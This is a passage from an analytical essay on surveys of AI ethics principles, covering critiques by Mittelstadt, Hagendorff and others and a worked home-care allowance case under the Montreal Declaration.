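Jobin and colleagues handled the environment better because they kept sustainability as a separate category, even though only 14 documents mentioned it. They did the same for solidarity, which appeared in only six, so readers can at least see that these subjects are rare. Jobin and colleagues also argued that the neglect of sustainability was a particular problem because AI needs so much computing power and therefore energy. But the version of the declaration they read had no principle on the environment. Fjeld and colleagues read the version that had one, but their survey had no theme for it.

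### Later and larger surveys

Ienca and Vayena (2020), two of the three researchers behind the survey of 84 documents, later wrote a provisional report for the Council of Europe that mapped non-binding AI guidelines together with other ethical and legal frameworks.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) expanded the corpus to 200 documents and sorted their contents under 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in 165 documents, followed by reliability and safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. These five closely match the principles on which Jobin and colleagues had found convergence in a corpus less than half the size.

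How the rarer subjects are recorded depends much more on the choice of categories. Corrêa and colleagues have a category for sustainability, where a principle like Montreal's tenth clearly fits. They also have one for labour rights, which covers some of what Jobin and colleagues had found under solidarity, but solidarity is not among their 17 categories. An article such as Montreal's 4.3, on duties that require good human relationships, would have to go under a heading such as human-centredness or dignity.

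## Does agreement on principles show agreement on what to do?

Most organisations that publish AI principles favour transparency, fairness and privacy, but they could still build and use AI in incompatible ways. Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that this was likely. He compared AI development with medicine, the source of four of Floridi and Cowls's five principles, and concluded that principles had worked better in medicine for reasons that do not apply to AI.

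### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. When two principles conflict, everyone involved can appeal to that aim and that duty. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company that builds a pricing model for an insurer owes its duties to its shareholders, and the people whose premiums go up are not its customers. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals are under commercial pressure too, but strict regulation limits how they can respond to it. He also allows that public bodies using AI may have an implicit commitment to the public interest.

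Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared history like this. They may never meet the people their systems harm, and the harm often can't be traced to one person's decision.

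Third, medicine has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Clinicians follow policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional bodies have developed from principles such as autonomy and justice, and rarely reason from the principles directly. In AI, someone has to turn "fairness" into a rule for a particular use and then into a requirement for the software, and each step involves a moral decision. Mittelstadt argues that consensus on the principle does not justify these decisions, so each needs its own defence.

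A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but someone expelled from a professional body in computing can keep working.

Some of these gaps are about compliance rather than agreement, since a developer who faces no penalty may understand a principle and still ignore it. The case for hidden disagreement depends mostly on the third gap and on what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which are ideas, such as fairness and dignity, that people can reasonably interpret differently because of their political and philosophical beliefs. Organisations that all endorse fairness may therefore agree only on the word. Mittelstadt accepts that vague words can be useful because they let people adapt a principle to its context, but he warns against mistaking a compromise for a consensus.

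### An opaque system and a home-care allowance

The Montreal Declaration is a good test of this argument because its 62 articles are more detailed than most principles. A hypothetical agency in Quebec can give 700 people an allowance for care at home. It uses an AI system that predicts, more accurately than its caseworkers, who will end up in hospital if they don't get help. But nobody can tell why the system ranks one applicant above another.

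Article 5.5 of the Montréal Declaration requires the agency to publish the system's code. The article's exception for dangerous misuse would hardly cover applicants who learn to exaggerate their symptoms. However, publishing the code may not achieve much, because the behaviour of a system trained on data depends largely on the numbers it has learned, and the article mentions only code.

Article 9.2 requires a human to make the final decision, because the allowance affects people's quality of life and there is normally time to consider an application. The article also makes an exception for "circumstance", but if the agency's staff shortage were enough to qualify, the rule would rarely apply. The decision must also be "free and informed", so a caseworker who sees only a score and approves it does not meet the standard.

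Under article 5.2 of the Montreal Declaration, a woman whose application fails should be able to get a justification that she understands and that covers the most important factors. It should take the same form as the justification we would demand of a human, and human caseworkers don't give full explanations. The article is more lenient than a House of Lords committee's principle that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation". The agency might use a second program to estimate which factors mattered most, such as the woman's age and the absence of recent falls. The declaration's glossary requires reasons that "motivate" the decision, so a plausible story invented afterwards would not qualify. But the declaration does not specify how accurate the estimate must be.

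Article 6.1 forbids designing or training AI in a way that creates, reinforces or reproduces discrimination. Suppose two ethnic groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second appear to need the allowance. If the agency gives it to all 700, it accepts 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. If it accepts 35% of each group instead, 150 people in the first group go without help they appear to need, while 150 in the second get help they don't appear to need.

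The second group's need may appear low only because its members have had trouble seeing a doctor and so have less complete medical records. In that case, a system that goes by need would reproduce discrimination, even though going by need looks clearly better. Article 6.1 gives the agency a reason to check for this but provides no measure of discrimination.

Two of the principles also conflict. Under the well-being principle, AI must help people improve their health, which is a reason to keep the more accurate system. Article 5.2 is a reason to drop it if the agency cannot justify the system's decisions. The declaration's rules for interpreting its principles do not rank the two, and the rule that one principle's scope ends where another's begins helps little when both apply to the same decision.

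At least two readings are coherent. The first requires the agency to wait until it can explain the system. The second allows a caseworker to treat the score as one piece of evidence, make the decision and give her own reasons. The second is probably better because the agency can still use the prediction. But if she always follows the score, the reasons she gives are not the real ones, and if she often departs from it, the agency may lose much of the added accuracy.

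Article 5.1 alone might decide whether the agency can use the system, because it requires such a system to be intelligible to its creators. The glossary defines a system as intelligible when a person with the necessary knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. The agency can use the system if a general understanding of how the model works is enough, but not if the creators must be able to follow how it reached a particular ranking.

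Under the declaration, the agency must therefore publish its code and cannot leave the final decision to the system. Mittelstadt's complaint that principles are too vague to guide action is only partly true of the declaration. But the surveys did not find agreement on the articles that impose these requirements. Many organisations endorse transparency or human control without requiring agencies to publish code or keep the final decision with a person.

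Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, explain why this is to be expected. Nearly everyone can support AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold people to, but it applies to one sector and has many opponents.

Whittlestone and colleagues propose studying the tensions between principles directly. Their examples include an algorithm that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but whose results cannot be fully explained. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, and others exist only because of the current state of technology or society. If researchers found a way to explain the home-care system without making it less accurate, the agency's dilemma would largely disappear. Until then, waiting for a better method also harms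 the people who need care now. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, Whittlestone and colleagues want extensive public engagement, because cost-benefit analysis can conceal value judgements.

### Two critics who read different versions

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), examined the assumptions in seven public statements on AI ethics, including Montreal's. They concluded that the statements treat AI as inevitable, give experts the job of overseeing it and offer better design as the only remedy. The statements barely discuss the option of not building a system, and they scrutinise designers' decisions much more than companies' business decisions.

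They read the 2017 draft. Their sample ends in May 2018, and they quote the draft's phrase "all sentient creatures" and discuss knowledge as one of its values. They noticed that the draft's material on justice mentioned the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle itself dealt only with promoting justice and ending discrimination.

The final text answers some of this criticism. Article 7.6 calls for a diverse supply of AI systems to prevent monopolies, and article 6.5 would recognise people's online activity as labour that creates value. Several articles forbid a use outright instead of asking for a better design. Article 2.3, for example, bars public institutions from using AI to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life. The charge of expert control is also weaker against Montreal than against the other statements, which is where Greene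 and colleagues draw their examples. Still, article 5.6 gives citizens a say only over public systems. If a private company's product complied with every article, the public would have no right under the declaration to reject it.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines, including the 2018 text of the Montreal Declaration. He checked each for 22 issues and found 11 in the Montreal Declaration and 12 in the Asilomar principles. Only the Montreal Declaration and a 2019 AI Now Institute report explicitly addressed democratic control of AI, and only they prohibited using AI to impose a way of life on people.

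However, Hagendorff overlooked parts of the declaration. He writes that virtually no guideline deals with AI's hidden social and environmental costs, such as mining, electronic waste, energy use and badly paid data work, and names only the AI Now report as an exception. Articles 10.1 to 10.3 of the declaration cover energy, waste and the extraction of resources, and article 6.4 calls for acceptable working conditions at every stage, explicitly including data processing. He also lists cruelty to humanlike machines among the neglected subjects, but article 4.5 discourages it.

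His explanation for the agreement is more persuasive. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80% of the guidelines, and engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes for them. If that is why they are so common, a high count may show which problems are convenient to work on rather than which are most important. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) make a related objection to using frequency to identify minimum requirements, because doing so excludes many other principles. Montreal's principle of solidarity would clearly be one of them.

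### Whether a code changes decisions

Hagendorff also thinks that guidelines mostly fail to influence what people do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) provide his main experimental evidence in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

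Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 people to see the ACM code and told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

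Hagendorff takes this to mean that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero", a stronger claim than the experiment supports. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an effect and that they measured intentions, not behaviour. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to that message. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement in students' answers. In one about taking code home on a personal hard drive, 32 of the 34 students in the control group already chose to stay at work.

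One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build such software, and those who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result fits Mittelstadt's account of medicine, in which terrible failures often led the profession to change its ethical standards. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes affect behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

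### Is the agreement independent?

If many organisations had reached the same principles separately, that would be some evidence that the principles are sound. Whittlestone and colleagues doubted that they had, since the groups may have read similar papers and built on one another's work.

There are clear signs that some sets of AI principles borrowed from others. One Asilomar principle is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the Partnership on AI and UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, use almost the same sentence. The European Commission's expert group on AI proposed the principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which are very close to those Floridi and Cowls set out. Floridi was a member of the group, and its guidelines then influenced those of the OECD.

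These connections affect a table of five texts that *From What to How* (2019), by Morley, Floridi and colleagues, presents as evidence of an emerging consensus. Floridi co-wrote two of the texts and sat on the expert group behind a third, the EU's guidelines. The fourth is the OECD's recommendation, and only the fifth, the Beijing AI Principles, has no obvious connection to him. *From What to How* itself calls the consensus fragile, but for a different reason. The texts have gaps and use different terms, so they may not mean the same thing.

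When documents borrow principles from one another, researchers should not count each new one as independent evidence of agreement. The agreement still has value. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's principles, for example, and their citizens can hold them to that commitment whoever drafted the text.

Montreal's consultation brought in people outside this circle, but they began with seven values that experts had already chosen.

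### What principles can still do

Few defenders of principles claim that principles are sufficient. Fjeld and colleagues call them a "starting place" for governance. Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, distinguishes two roles for principles and concedes that the usual one, as a starting point for specific rules, is vulnerable to the critics' objections. In their other, cultural role, principles can help maintain values and norms that make AI developers readier to accept and follow explicit rules, so Seger wants principles to accompany external regulation, not replace it. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites gives this some support, since it found that culture affected whether codes worked, but this doesn't show that publishing principles creates the right culture.

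Montreal's drafters can also point to their use of public deliberation, which the declaration presents as a way to strengthen the legitimacy of its proposals. The researcher Ben Wagner has criticised companies and governments for turning to ethics without any institutions behind it, but he explicitly exempted Montreal from this criticism when he testified to Canadian parliamentarians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. His criteria for serious ethical frameworks include external participation and external oversight. Montreal has a good claim to the first, but the declaration creates no body to check whether its signatories comply.

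Mittelstadt's point about justification also applies to legitimacy. Citizens who discussed fairness in a workshop did not thereby approve a particular measure of discrimination for a home-care system. Article 5.6 would partly address this by letting the agency's clients and other citizens debate the system's purpose and limits. That would at least give a procedure for the stage where, according to Mittelstadt, agreement on principles ends.

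In 2019 Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term. The EU has since passed its AI Act, and new powers to enforce it took effect in August 2026. For companies subject to these powers, this narrows the gap in accountability he described between AI development and medicine, because breaking a rule can now have legal consequences. It does not give developers a shared aim or a professional history. Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users and to the people whose data AI systems process. Penalties alone would not meet that condition, since a company can obey a law without having to put anyone else's interests first.

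Enforcement could also help with the problem of interpretation. Regulators and courts have to decide actual cases, and a ruling on whether an estimated explanation is good enough would give later developers a precedent like those hospitals have. The EU's rulings would not bind an agency in Quebec. People who already disagreed about fairness might still think a ruling was wrong, but they would know what the law required of them.
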